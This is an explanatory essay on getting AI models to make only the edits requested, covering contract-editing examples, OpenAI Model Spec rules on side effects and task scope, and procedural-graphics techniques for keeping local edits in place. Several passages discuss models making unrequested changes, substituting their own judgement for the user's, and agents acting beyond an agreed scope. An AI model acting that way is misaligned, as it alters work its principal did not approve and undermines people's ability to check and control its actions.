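# Fine-Grained Steerability: Getting AI Models to Change Only What They Are Asked to Change

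## What a precise edit is and why it bears on alignment

Fine-grained steerability is the ability of an AI model to make the change a person asks for and leave everything else alone. It matters most when someone already has a contract, program, essay or picture, is mostly content with it, and wants one thing changed. Models now do a great deal of this editing. They can make the requested change correctly but alter other things too, and ordinary tests of correctness do not catch this failure.

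Suppose a freelance designer's contract requires a client to pay by 1 March, and she asks a model to move the payment date to 15 March. The requested change is the new date in the payment clause. But a later clause charges interest from 2 March, and another promises the client a reminder on 19 February, ten days before payment is due. If those dates stay the same, the client will owe interest on money that is not yet due. Updates to those dates are entailed changes, which the request did not name but the requested edit requires. Similarly, when a programmer renames a function, every line that calls it needs the new name.

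Now suppose the model also changes "reasonable endeavours" to "best efforts", merges two short clauses and deletes a sentence that repeats an earlier one. These are side effects, because the designer did not ask for them and the new date does not require them. The deletion may be an improvement, but "best efforts" can bind her to a stricter duty than she had agreed to, and she has no reason to look for that change because she asked only for a new date.

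The line between an entailed change and a side effect is not always clear. Suppose the contract expires on 10 March, before the new payment date. The model could reasonably extend the contract or leave it as it is, since a duty to pay often continues after a contract ends. That choice belongs to the designer, so the model should point out the conflict and leave the expiry date alone. As a rough test, a change is entailed if the request fails without it and there is only one reasonable way to make it. Some cases will still be open to dispute.

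The designer is the principal here, the person or organisation on whose instructions the model acts. She wants a local edit, a change to one part or one property of an existing work. A property can run through the whole work, so switching an essay to British spelling is a local edit even though it touches every page. Edit fidelity is how closely the result keeps to the requested and entailed changes, and a model can fall short of it in two ways. If *R* is the set of requested changes, *E* the entailed ones and *M* the changes the model actually made, then a side effect is any change in *M* but not in *R* ∪ *E*, and an omission is any change in *R* ∪ *E* but not in *M*. A model that alters only the one date has no side effects, but its omissions leave the contract broken. Over-editing is the opposite fault, in which the model does what the principal asked but changes more than the request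 required.

### Other things called steerability

*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) uses "steerability" to mean how well a person with a specific goal can get a model to meet it, as distinct from what the model can produce at all. Edit fidelity is one part of steerability in this sense. Other researchers use the word for abilities that have little to do with preserving what the user didn't ask to change.

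One of these is the adoption of a persona or viewpoint. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, measured how far a prompt can move a model along dimensions such as agreeableness, conscientiousness or political liberalism. They added a number of statements, *k*, to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), for instance that it is important to do a thorough job. Then they showed the model a further statement, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks, and asked whether it was something the model would say. The yes and no answers gave them a distribution of scores on that dimension, with and without steering, from which they computed an index:

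$$\gamma^{+}_{k} = \frac{W(p,\, p^{+}_{\max}) - W(p^{+}_{k},\, p^{+}_{\max})}{W(p^{+}_{\max},\, p^{-}_{\max})}$$

Here *p* is the unsteered distribution and *p*⁺ₖ is the distribution after *k* statements in the positive direction. The two distributions marked "max" are the extremes, one with every answer positive and the other with every answer negative. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. The index measures how far the prompt moved the model's answers in the positive direction, as a share of the distance between the two extremes. It is negative if the answers moved the wrong way. In a simplified yes-or-no case, a model that goes from 60% positive answers to 80% scores 0.2. Because it started at 60%, it could not have scored more than 0.4.

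More statements generally moved the models further, and the more advanced models moved further and levelled off sooner. Many models moved more easily in one direction than the other, and some resisted positive steering on certain dimensions altogether. The six were small models of the time from IBM, Meta and Microsoft, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The benchmark's design is more relevant here, because a precise edit must also leave everything else unchanged. Each statement counts towards one dimension only, so the benchmark cannot detect whether a prompt for conscientiousness also shifted the model's politics, a limitation Miehling and colleagues acknowledge.

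"Steering" is also the usual word for adjusting a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Miehling and colleagues distinguish this from prompting and point out that it requires access to the model's internals while it runs. A typical user, such as the designer with her contract, doesn't have that access and can only describe the change she wants in writing.

Edit fidelity is most easily confused with following a checklist. Test-makers give a model a list of instructions, such as "under 200 words", "no bullet points" and "mention the deadline twice", and a grader checks whether the model followed each one. A model told to "change the payment date to 15 March" could pass every check and still rewrite half the contract. The list could include "change nothing else", but the grader would need an original to compare the result with, and a task that starts from a blank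 page has none.

### Alignment, capability or interface

A model is aligned with its principal, as the term is used here, when it acts on what the principal intends. The argument for treating over-editing as an alignment problem starts from the model's ability to do better. A model that can redraft a contract can surely change three dates and copy out the rest, and it had the request in its input. Yet its output fits a general pattern of good contract prose, absorbed in training, more closely than it fits the request. The problem is therefore which standard the output follows, and a more skilled model that followed the same standard would still over-edit, though its prose would be more fluent.

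Side effects also make edits harder to oversee, because people check where they expect the edit to be, and side effects occur elsewhere. The designer can reread the entire contract, which takes most of the time she hoped to save, or sign a text she has not really approved. Software that highlights every difference helps, as long as the differences are few enough to read.

One can argue instead that unrequested changes are entirely a problem of capability or interface design. When a chat system edits a document by regenerating all of it, each word carries some chance of a slip towards a more common phrase. A comma that vanishes from page nine is then a copying mistake, which a product that let the model replace only the payment clause would have prevented. The word "misalignment" also stops being useful if it covers every departure from what someone wanted, since it would then include arithmetic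 errors. Vafa and colleagues don't take a side. They expect steerability to improve through "new interfaces and alignment techniques", and producibility through architecture and training data.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 27, 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) separated misaligned goals, where the model pursues the wrong objective, from execution errors, where the model understands the task but makes a mistake in carrying it out. Its example of a misaligned goal is a model that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when asked to clean it up. Over-editing can be either kind of failure. The lost comma is an execution error, while "best efforts" looks more like the wrong objective, though it is hard to be sure from one case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the October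 29, 2026 edition groups both as failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them separate. He seems right about over-editing, because the two faults need different fixes.

Two experiments could help separate these explanations. The easier one adds a preservation instruction, which tells the model to keep everything else as it is. If the side effects disappear, the model was already able to make the narrow edit and its default behaviour was at fault. If they persist, a lack of skill becomes more likely. The second experiment has the same model return only the altered passages. If the side effects then disappear, they were probably copying errors.

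The direction of the changes also helps distinguish slips from a standard absorbed in training. Slips should make the text better in some cases and worse in others, whereas a learned standard should push it the same way each time, towards longer, smoother or more cautious text. Slips should also become rarer as models improve, while a learned preference for polish might not. The persona results of Miehling and colleagues are limited evidence because they come from a different task, but they show some of both patterns. More advanced models were easier to steer, yet their resistance leaned in particular directions. A mixture is the most likely explanation for editing as well.

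### How neglected it is

To call this a neglected part of alignment is a stronger claim, and it holds only in places.

It holds fairly well for the scores people use to compare general-purpose models. A pass rate counts the programs that pass their tests, and a repair to a one-line bug can pass whether it changes that line or adds 60 new ones. In a preference ranking, a rater picks the better of two answers. Unless the rater also has the original and compares the answers with it, she may well prefer a smoother contract to a more faithful one. Checklists have the gap described above. Vafa and colleagues make a related complaint that the standard measures for image models assess the quality of the pictures, not whether a person could have steered the model to the picture she wanted.

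The claim is wrong in specialised fields. Researchers in image editing have for years measured how much of a picture outside the edited region stays the same. Researchers in automatic program repair have long preferred small patches, partly because a sprawling patch may pass the tests by accident. Both fields always have an original to compare against, which is probably much of why they developed these practices.

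Developers have also given the problem some attention, so it is fairer to call it unevenly measured than neglected. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented OpenAI's suite for measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec. The 2025 edition of the Model Spec has an explicit rule against unrequested changes, so the suite has good reason to test for them, although an overall score can easily hide the results for one rule among dozens.

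### What developers have published about the scope of a request

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec has a rule that matches the contract almost exactly. When the model is asked to transform a text, for example by translating, annotating or reformatting it, it should not change any aspect that the user or developer did not ask it to change.

OpenAI illustrates this with a short Python function meant to find the smallest number in a list. The function starts its running minimum at 0, so it wrongly returns 0 for a list of positive numbers. A developer asks the model to add type annotations (labels stating what type of value each variable holds) and to output only the code. The approved answer adds the labels, changes the starting value from 0 to 0.0 to match its label, and leaves the bug in. The answer that OpenAI marks as a violation fixes the bug by starting the minimum at infinity. When the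 same request comes from a user in a chat, the approved code is identical, but the model adds a note explaining the possible bug and a way to fix it.

OpenAI presents the change from 0 to 0.0 in this example as entailed by the labels. However, Python's type checkers accept a whole number where the label specifies a decimal one, so a strict reader could call the change a very small side effect.

For actions more generally, the 2025 edition separates steps that are logically necessary to fulfil a request from steps that the request does not clearly imply. The model should announce the necessary steps without waiting for approval, and ask before taking the others. This distinction is close to the one between entailed changes and side effects. For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on a scope that sets the permitted sub-goals, the acceptable costs and when the model must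 stop and ask. The model may not leave that scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest.

OpenAI uses "side effects" more broadly than the contract example does. The term includes money spent, emails sent and files deleted, some of which are part of the job, such as buying the ticket for a trip the user asked the model to book. The rules on editing and on side effects also had different standing in 2025. The editing rule appeared in a chapter about doing good work, near the guidance on factual errors, and users could override it. The rule on controlling side effects belonged to the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions prevail, at the "root" level that no user or developer can override. OpenAI thus treated an unrequested edit as poor work rather than as a breach of authority, which is how it treated an unrequested action, and this gives the capability view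 some support.

The October 2026 edition narrowed the difference. According to Mowshowitz, who regrets the change, OpenAI moved the control of side effects down to the user level. He says the model must still treat the side effects of its actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expanded its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, and that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

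The emphasis has meanwhile shifted towards judgement. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described a model that fills in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* went further and said that as models become more capable, it is increasingly important that they do more than interpret specific instructions, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

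Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution*, sets out the company's intentions for the values and behaviour of its model Claude. The company calls the text the final authority on its vision for Claude, but concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Under Anthropic's approach, whether to edit the "reasonable endeavours" clause depends more on what a conscientious professional would do. A good paralegal would leave the clause alone and send the designer a note, so the two approaches may lead to similar results in this case.

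### When people want more than they asked for

One objection to precise editing is that people often want more than they ask for. If the client's name is misspelt in the payment clause, the designer would probably be glad to have it corrected. Someone who pastes in an error message without instructions is hoping for an explanation. In a passage of the 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI acknowledges that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not anticipate. OpenAI also warns there against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants and substitutes its own judgement. The model may raise considerations that the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made.

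Fidelity is measured against the request, not by the size of the edit, and part of the complaint misunderstands this. "Make this contract readable for someone with no legal training" calls for changes to nearly every sentence, so a model that altered three words would have failed. Context can also widen a request. If the designer said last week that she always wants typing errors fixed, then her request covers the misspelt name. For tasks where surprise is welcome, such as brainstorming or fiction, the 2025 edition encourages the model to go beyond the obvious.

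A misspelt name that nobody has mentioned is a harder case. Adding a note is usually better than correcting the name silently. The designer has to read an extra line, but she can simply say yes if the model guessed right. A silent correction saves her that line, but some companies do spell their names oddly, and if the guess is wrong she may find out from the client. Fidelity to the request has a bigger drawback when no person reads the output. In OpenAI's example for developers, the model returns the faulty function without comment, and the bug passes into the next program. A developer who doesn't want this has to ask for the repair.

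### From small edits to the actions of agents

Small unrequested edits would matter more if they predicted larger unrequested actions by agents, the systems that run commands, send messages and change files on someone's behalf. There is some reason to expect a connection, since in both cases the model does something that its principal neither requested nor needed, and a coding agent is already acting when it edits a file. But the causes could differ. An agent may exceed its scope because it meets an obstacle to its goal, and a model asked to change a payment date meets no such obstacle. A model that tends to polish prose might also be careful with a delete command.

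Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of October 9, 2026 with examples of unintended actions by Claude, seen in evaluations and in the company's internal use. These examples show that such actions happen. To find out whether over-editing predicts them, researchers would have to score the same models on edits whose correct extent is known and on agent tasks that offer a tempting shortcut outside the agreed scope. They would also have to account for the fact that stronger models may do better at both. It would be more convincing still to train a model to make narrower edits, without changing anything else about its training, and test whether it also keeps to its scope as an agent. Without such results, the connection is a conjecture, and a low score for edit fidelity is no evidence that a model is unsafe as an agent.

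## How procedural graphics keeps local changes in place

Designers of virtual cities ran into the problem of local edits well before developers of language models did. A film or game may need thousands of buildings, so studios often generate them with a procedural system, software that produces shapes, textures or whole worlds from rules and parameters. When a user changes one setting, the system may rebuild the whole building, which can erase anything she had adjusted by hand, much as a chat system may rewrite an entire contract to change one date. Graphics researchers had the advantage of being able to inspect every rule and part.

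### A building made from rules

Many procedural systems for architecture use a shape grammar, a set of rules that replace one shape with other, more detailed shapes. In 2006, Müller, Wonka and colleagues, in *Procedural Modeling of Buildings*, introduced CGA shape, a grammar for buildings that much of the later work builds on. The help pages of ArcGIS CityEngine, a commercial city generator, give a short example of such a grammar. Simplified and put into words, it goes like this:

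```
Plot    →  a Block, 10 m high
Block   →  Floors, each about 2 m high, stacked to the top
Floor   →  one Facade for each side
Facade  →  Bays, each about 2 m wide, repeated along the wall
Bay     →  a Window, 1 m high, with wall around it
```

The software begins with a starting shape, here the outline of the plot, and applies rules until none fits. A plot eight metres square becomes a block with five floors. Each floor has four facades with four bays each, and each bay has one window, which makes 80 windows. Every time a rule replaces a shape, the software stores the new shapes under the old one, building a tree of parts with the block near the root and the windows at the tips.

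So five lines can describe a whole building, and the same five lines describe a different building if the plot is longer or the height changes. But such a short description makes local edits difficult. A single parameter in the grammar sets the height of all 80 windows. If an artist raises it to 1.2 metres to make one window taller, the other 79 change as a side effect, and no setting of the parameter changes only one.

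She used to have to rewrite the grammar to get around this. To enlarge the third window on the second floor of the front, she would change the Block rule to give the second floor its own name. She would then write one rule to single out the front facade of that floor, another to single out the third bay of that facade, and a third to give that bay a taller window. An unusual window on another floor would require most of these changes again, and after a few dozen such exceptions, they would make up most of the grammar.

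### Selecting a window and keeping the change

*Interactive Visual Editing of Grammars for Procedural Architecture* (Lipp, Wonka and Wimmer, 2008) presented an editor that lets an artist click on a building's window in the picture and change it there, without changing the grammar. Lipp, Wonka and Wimmer had to solve two problems to build it.

An artist often wants to change a group of windows rather than one or all of them, and selecting that group can be difficult. If the group is a floor, she can pick that floor's node in the tree and the software will change everything under that node. A column is harder to select because the grammar divides the building into floors before it divides the floors into bays. The windows above a door therefore lie on separate branches, and no single node contains only that column.

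The persistence problem is that an earlier edit can be lost when the software generates the work again. Suppose an artist enlarges one window and then makes the building taller. The software builds a new tree from the rules, and since the rules don't include the enlargement, the window returns to its old size. Saving the edit isn't enough, because the new tree may differ from the old one and the software has to find where the edit belongs. Engineers who design parts with parametric software knew a version of this problem, and Lipp and colleagues cite a judgement from 2002 that nobody had a general solution. Their own solution is specific to systems that produce a tree.

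It depends on locators, stored descriptions of which generated part an edit applies to. An exact locator records the whole path from the root of the tree to the part. In one of their examples the path is

$$\{a,\ 1,\ S_y,\ 2,\ b,\ 1,\ S_x,\ 3\}$$

Here *a* is the facade and *S<sub>y</sub>* is the command that splits it into floors. The path takes the second branch of *S<sub>y</sub>* to a floor, *b*, and then the third branch of *S<sub>x</sub>*, the command that splits the floor into columns. The branch numbers alone would identify the window, but the names let the software check, after a change, that the path still runs through the same kinds of shape.

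A semantic locator for the same window is (F = 2, C = 3), meaning floor 2, column 3. To set this up, the user drags a "floor" or "column" tag onto the splitting rules once, or the software guesses the tags from the sizes of the parts. Leaving out the floor selects column 3 on every floor, which solves the selection problem. In the designer's contract from the previous section, "the third sentence on page four" would be close to an exact locator and "the second sentence of the payment clause" to a semantic one. If someone adds a page at the front, only the second description still identifies the right sentence.

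To make edits persist, the editor stores each one outside the grammar as a locator paired with a new value. When the artist changes the building's height, the software deletes the entire tree and rebuilds it from the plot. Each time it adds a shape, it computes the shape's locator and checks it against the stored edits. If one matches, the software attaches the stored value to the new shape, and the value applies to everything generated beneath it. An edit can also fix a choice that the grammar would otherwise make at random, such as which of two window types to use.

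When edits at different levels conflict, the one lower in the tree takes precedence. This rule is sensible, but it can surprise people because an earlier exception can override a later general instruction. In ArcGIS's *Tutorial 20*, the user enlarges one window on the ground floor and then enlarges the whole ground floor. Every other window changes, but the first keeps its own lower-level edit until the user finds and resets it. To help users find such edits, CityEngine marks attributes that have an edit at a higher or lower level.

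### Where an edit lands when the building grows

Windows in front of a staircase are often smaller than the rest. Suppose the artist has a facade eight metres wide, with four columns of windows, and shrinks the windows in column 3 because there is a staircase behind them. Then she widens the facade to twelve metres, and the grammar adds two columns to fill the space. It isn't obvious which column should now have the small windows.

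Lipp and colleagues handle this with anchors. A locator can count from the left, right or centre horizontally, and from the bottom, top or centre vertically. If *N* is the number of columns and *c* is the column's number from the left, a left-anchored locator stores *c*, a right-anchored one stores *N* − *c*, and a centred one stores *N*/2 − *c*. After regeneration, the software recalculates *c* from the stored value and the new *N*.

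| Anchor | Stored number | With 4 columns | With 6 columns | With 2 columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | column 3 | column 3 | nowhere |
| Centre | 2 − 3 = −1 | column 3 | column 4 | column 2 |
| Right | 4 − 3 = 1 | column 3 | column 5 | column 1 |

With the left anchor, the edit stays in column 3, as if the builder had added both new columns on the right. The right anchor moves it to column 5, as if both had been added on the left, and the centre anchor moves it to column 4, as if one had been added on each side. All three are consistent with the artist's edit, since she chose the column when there were only four. By default, the editor uses the closest anchor and prefers a border to the centre in a tie. Going by the stored numbers, column 3 is one step from both the centre and the right, so the small windows would move to column 5 unless she chose another anchor.

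That could well be wrong. If she had placed the door under column 3 with a separate edit anchored to the left, the door would stay put while the staircase windows moved two columns away. Both edits would survive exactly as stored, but the facade would make no sense. The stored list doesn't record that the two edits belong together.

When the facade shrinks to two columns, the column targeted by the left-anchored edit no longer exists. Lipp and colleagues call such a locator structurally invalid, and their editor keeps it because it often becomes valid again when the artist widens the building. A semantically invalid locator no longer fits the tree at all, typically because someone has changed the rules. For example, two of their facades look almost the same, but one grammar gives a window the locator (F = 2, C = 3) and the other gives its counterpart (C = 2, F = 2, C = 2), because the second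 grammar first divides the wall into wide columns and then splits one of them again. The editor can translate between the two by counting columns from left to right, however the rules nest them. If the rules also shift parts sideways after splitting, the count can be off and the edit can be applied to a neighbouring position.

The translation runs only when the artist picks the edit from a colour-coded list and confirms it. Lipp and colleagues chose this design because, they say, artists generally prefer direct control to heuristics that run by themselves. It also lets the artist know when an edit no longer fits. If the system silently dropped or moved the edit, she would have to discover this in the finished scene.

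The evidence that this helps artists was informal. Lipp and colleagues gave the editor to artists at a company they worked with and asked them to make a building and note any difficulties. The artists found dragging the dividing lines of a facade much more intuitive than editing rules as text. They also found it hard to see how rules depended on each other, and would have preferred to model from examples without using rules at all. The researchers did not measure how often a stored edit came back in the right place, which would be the most useful figure.

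### Finding places to edit without tags

The 2008 method required someone to tag the rules, and the artist still had to search the tree for a level at which an edit was useful. In *Local Editing of Procedural Models*, Lipp, Specht and colleagues (2019) aimed to remove both tasks. They observed that professional tools still often forced artists to give up much of the benefit of procedural generation by editing "baked" results, finished geometry that is no longer connected to the rules.

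Their algorithm works upwards from the attributes in a model, such as window height, and looks for what they call good edit locations. These should be meaningful and not duplicate each other. On a facade with a single bay, for instance, setting the window height for the facade has the same effect as setting it for the bay, so a user doesn't need both options.

For each edit, the software then builds a meta-locator, which describes the part by its local spatial context. It does this separately for every attribute, so the description of where a window's height applies needn't change when someone reorganises the rules for another attribute. Lipp and colleagues say this independence makes the edits robust to changes in the procedural system itself. They also use meta-locators to select several parts at once and to transfer edits to a different model. They report that a user study and several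 real examples support the approach.

CityEngine detects patterns such as columns automatically, and a user can select all the windows above a door with one key. But according to the ArcGIS tutorial, local edits may be lost if the structure of the tree changes, so it recommends making them only once the code is finished. This is a serious restriction for a studio that revises its rules until the last week.

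The tutorial also illustrates a problem with additions. A user who wants to add a balcony to one window has no balcony to click on yet. The grammar therefore has to generate the balcony, or an empty space for it, next to a part that always exists, so that the user can select the window instead. Adding a clause to a contract poses the same problem, and people solve it by referring to an existing clause, as in "after the payment clause".

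### User control against automatic consistency

Changing a road affects its surroundings more than resizing a window does. *Integrating procedural generation and manual editing of virtual worlds* (Smelik, Tutenel and colleagues, 2010) describes SketchaWorld, a system for designing whole landscapes, where almost everything touches something else. A designer sketches a river, a road and the outline of a town, and the software fills in the detail. If the road crosses the river, the software adds a bridge without being asked. It can make this entailed change because it has rules about which features affect which others and which take priority.

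The same group found no standard solution to three problems that arise once designers also edit the generated world by hand. The first is a harder form of the persistence problem. Suppose a designer has rerouted some streets in a generated city and added a park in a suburb. She then draws a river through the centre, and the software regenerates the city. Far from the river, the new streets may resemble the old ones, so it would make sense to restore the park and some of the rerouting. Near the river, the streets she changed may have no counterpart. Smelik and colleagues saw no straightforward way to decide whether to restore an old edit or where to put it.

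Rules that keep a scene consistent can also override the designer. Without any automatic rules, designers can leave streets running through buildings and trees standing in river beds, and must fix these errors themselves. But if the rules are strict, a tree that a designer moves to a rocky hill may disappear because the software classifies the spot as unsuitable for that species. The system has then treated her instruction as an error, much like the model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, which OpenAI warns against in its Model Spec. In SketchaWorld, though, the rule responsible is written down and somebody can change it.

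The remaining problem is the workflow, especially undo. Storing a copy of the world after every step takes too much memory. Regenerating the earlier state and reapplying the manual edits takes time, and it works only if the system can put each edit back in the right place.

Smelik and colleagues compared three approaches. In the first, designers generate first and then edit by hand, but cannot return to the generator afterwards. This avoids most of the difficulties and was close to existing practice, but it interrupts the back-and-forth in which designers work. In the second, designers have less to correct because they state more of what they want beforehand as constraints, for example that large vehicles must be able to follow a certain route through the city. Constraints suit broad intentions better than details such as the position of a particular tree.

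The most ambitious option lets designers mix manual edits and procedural generation freely. The system would store each feature's history of manual edits, replay it after regeneration, and look for the best match if the original part had gone. Designers could also restrain the automatic rules. They could group features so that houses move with their road, which would have kept the door and the staircase windows together. They could also lock an area against changes or limit how far the effects of an operation spread. Locking still involves a compromise, since Smelik and colleagues suggest a transition zone around the locked area to prevent an unnatural edge. They had not tested these proposals and expected to need a good deal of experimentation with designers.

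Others built parts of this. Lipp, Scherzer and colleagues (2010) made an editor for city layouts in which manual changes persist and every operation leaves a valid street plan. In ordinary tools, sliding a piece of a layout sideways can leave streets overlapping. Cura, Perret and Paparoditis (2018), in *Interactive In-Base Street Model Edit*, generated streets inside a database and stored the user's corrections in a separate table, which the software combines with the generated values each time it regenerates the streets. Earlier designs had hardly addressed a problem they ran into. When a user dragged a control point to alter a street corner, the software recalculated the point, and the database treated the recalculation as another user edit, which could set off an endless loop. They fixed this by letting the user edit only a proxy of the point, so the system could always distinguish a person's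 changes from regenerated ones.

In *A Survey on Procedural Modeling for Virtual Worlds* (2014), Smelik, Tutenel and colleagues gave "poor controllability" as the main reason why most procedural methods had not become a suitable alternative to modelling by hand. A small change to a parameter could set off a chain reaction through the whole model, and users often adjusted settings at random until the result was acceptable. The first requirement they listed for wider acceptance was regeneration that allows for manual edits, both local and global. They also stressed poor integration between different methods. These were specialists' judgements of their own field, and they didn't measure how much each obstacle mattered. Lipp and colleagues made much the same complaint about professional tools in 2019. Software that could generate an entire city had trouble winning over artists partly because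 it didn't preserve their changes to details such as windows.

### What carries over to generative models

The idea taken most directly from procedural graphics is to tell a model which part of a structure to edit. *HDSL* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a furnished room as a tree of zones, furniture and objects on surfaces, written in a format like a web page's. When a user asks for a change, the software retrieves the relevant branch with some of its surroundings, and a language model rewrites only that. A fixed procedure then merges the branch back into the tree. It takes changes only from the parts selected for editing, and it accepts deletions only if the user asked to remove or replace something.

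Li and colleagues compared this with having the same model rewrite the whole room, using eight edits. Full rewriting moved 23.8% of the objects that should have stayed in place and removed an average of 1.5 objects per edit. Editing the branch moved 4.3% and removed none. It also moved the target far enough to count in five of the eight cases, against four for full rewriting, so it didn't protect the other objects by doing less of what was asked. Eight edits is a very small sample. The model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a current one would probably copy the rest of the room more reliably. But branch editing should keep its advantage, because the merge procedure protects the other objects however well the model copies.

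Storing edits separately is less common in chat systems, where the only record of an earlier correction may be the current text and the conversation. A writing tool could keep a list like Lipp's, with entries such as "payment date: 15 March", and check it after each regeneration. This would detect the loss of anything on the list, though it would not prevent the gradual loss of other content over many rounds of AI editing. The tool would also need to record who made each change, as the street editor did, or it might preserve the model's own alterations as though the user had asked for them.

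Unlike a preservation instruction, a lock in a procedural system is enforced by the software. The 2008 editor also suggests a way to handle an edit that no longer fits, which is to keep it, mark it and let the person decide.

Neural models lack the explicit tree that procedural graphics uses to keep edits local. A locator in a shape grammar takes effect when the software creates the window. A neural image model has no step that creates only the third window, so a user can find that window in the finished picture but has nothing in the model to attach an edit to. One way to edit a 3D object, which *ViSculpt* (2026) uses as a baseline, is to render the object as an image, have a model edit the image, and reconstruct a 3D shape from the edited image. This process regenerates every part of the object, so the result is a new object that resembles the old one.

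In *What Makes a 3D Scene Editable?*, Patro, Mehra and Bhatia (2026) tested eight 3D scene editors on 240 combinations of scene and edit. Some editors store the scene in a neural radiance field, a single learned function that gives the colour and density at every point, so an update meant for a chair can also alter the wall. Others store it as a cloud of separate soft blobs, which the software can select or freeze one by one. On a scale where 1 means no change outside the target, three radiance-field editors averaged 0.63 and three blob-based editors averaged 0.79. Across all eight, the rank correlation between following the instruction and keeping the change local was only 0.14. With so few editors, the study could easily have missed a stronger relationship, and Patro and colleagues caution that the two groups differed in other ways besides how they stored the scene.

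Two of the systems show the trade-off between following instructions and locality. One repeatedly edits images of the whole scene and scored 0.71 for following instructions but 0.55 for locality. The other trains an editable field beside a frozen copy of the original and scored 0.62 for following instructions and 0.76 for locality. Patro and colleagues recommend choosing the target before generating anything and keeping a fixed reference. A locator and an external list of edits provide something similar.

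Some researchers add procedural structure back to generative models. In *Proc3D* (2026), a language model writes a graph of modelling operations with adjustable parameters, which the user can edit by hand or through further requests. *Pro-DG* (2025) uses a shape grammar for a facade's layout and a diffusion model, a type of image generator, for its appearance. Working out which parameter to change when a user drags the finished shape, rather than editing the parameters directly, is a separate problem.

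Text lies somewhere in between. A program has a syntax tree and a contract has numbered clauses, so software can select a part of either, even though the model that wrote it can't be edited part by part in the same way. Software can therefore replace one clause and lock the others, but that doesn't work for the designer's new payment date, which also requires changes to the locked interest and reminder clauses. A request to make the contract sound friendlier doesn't point to any particular clause. Li and colleagues' system has the same difficulty with broad changes of style, for which it may have to go back to rewriting the whole room.

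## Turning a change in the result into a change in the program

Locators and stored edits help once a user knows which parameter to change, but often she doesn't. A computer-aided design (CAD) model can have hundreds of parameters, even when the change she wants is easy to see on the screen, such as raising an edge. With inverse control, she drags the edge to where she wants it, and the software finds parameter values that put it there. If she can also still edit the program directly, this is called bidirectional editing.

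Even experienced users need help tracing a result back to its code. In *Introducing Bidirectional Programming in Constructive Solid Geometry-Based CAD*, Gonzalez, Kieken and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten users of OpenSCAD, a tool in which people write 3D shapes as code. The users reported trouble working out which line of code had produced which part of the model.

### Several answers to one drag

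Suppose a program draws a table from two parameters, the leg length *L* and the thickness *t* of the top. The legs stand on the floor and the top rests on them, so *L* sets both the height of the table and the position of its top. With legs of 70 cm and a top of 4 cm, the upper surface is at height *h* = 74 cm. The user drags that surface up to 80 cm. A change in the parameters moves it by

$$\Delta h = \frac{\partial h}{\partial L}\,\Delta L + \frac{\partial h}{\partial t}\,\Delta t = \Delta L + \Delta t$$

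Each derivative gives the distance the surface moves for each centimetre added to a parameter. Both equal 1 here, so any two changes that add up to 6 cm will move the surface to where she dragged it. The legs could grow to 76 cm, or they could stay at 70 cm while the slab thickens to 10 cm. She probably wants longer legs, but the software can't infer that from the drag.

An obvious rule is to pick the answer that disturbs the least, but the result depends on what one measures. If the top is 120 by 60 cm and each leg is 5 by 5 cm, three reasonable rules give three different tables:

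| What the software tries to keep | Leg length | Top thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, it just follows the derivatives | 73.0 cm | 7.0 cm |
| The position of every corner she didn't drag | 70.0 cm | 10.0 cm |
| The volume of wood | 76.1 cm | 3.9 cm |

The second rule moves only the surface she dragged, so by that measure it is a perfect local edit, but it produces a table that hardly anyone would want. Keeping the volume comes closest to her likely intention, because a thicker top uses far more wood than longer legs do, although it also makes the top almost a millimetre thinner. The movement of the top's underside is an entailed change if she wants a taller table and a side effect if she wants a thicker top. She can settle the matter by dragging both surfaces of the top together, which leaves 76 cm and 4 cm as the only solution.

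### Derivatives, constraints and a choice of results

*Differentiable 3D CAD Programs for Bidirectional Editing* (Cascaval, Shalah and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this for much larger programs. As a program runs, the system records every arithmetic step that contributes to the position of each vertex, or corner point. It then computes the derivative of every vertex position with respect to every parameter and compiles the formulas into fast machine code, so it can try new parameter values without running the CAD software again.

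When a user drags some of the vertices, the system looks for parameters *P* that minimise

$$\mathcal{E}(P) = \sum_{i \in D} \lVert V_i(P) - \bar{v}_i \rVert^2 + \gamma\, K(P)$$

Here *D* is the set of dragged vertices, *V*ᵢ(*P*) is where the program puts vertex *i*, and *v̄*ᵢ is where the user dropped it. The first term measures how far the dragged vertices end up from where the user dropped them. *K* measures how much has changed in something worth keeping, and *γ* sets the weight of *K*. The two terms often conflict, so a large *γ* can leave a vertex short of where the user dropped it.

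The search must also respect constraints, or the solver might satisfy the drag with a shape that could not exist. For instance, the length of an extruded part has to stay positive, and a bevel can't be wider than the edge it cuts. The program's author can add other constraints, such as a limit on the proportions of a rectangle.

Cascaval and colleagues offer several versions of *K* instead of looking for one correct version. They run the search once for each and show the user a gallery of results to choose from. One version keeps undragged vertices in place and penalises a vertex's movement more the further it is from the drag. It adds up plain distances rather than squared ones, which favours moving a few vertices a long way over moving all of them slightly. Other versions preserve edge lengths, parameter values, volume or the centre of mass, or spread the deformation smoothly.

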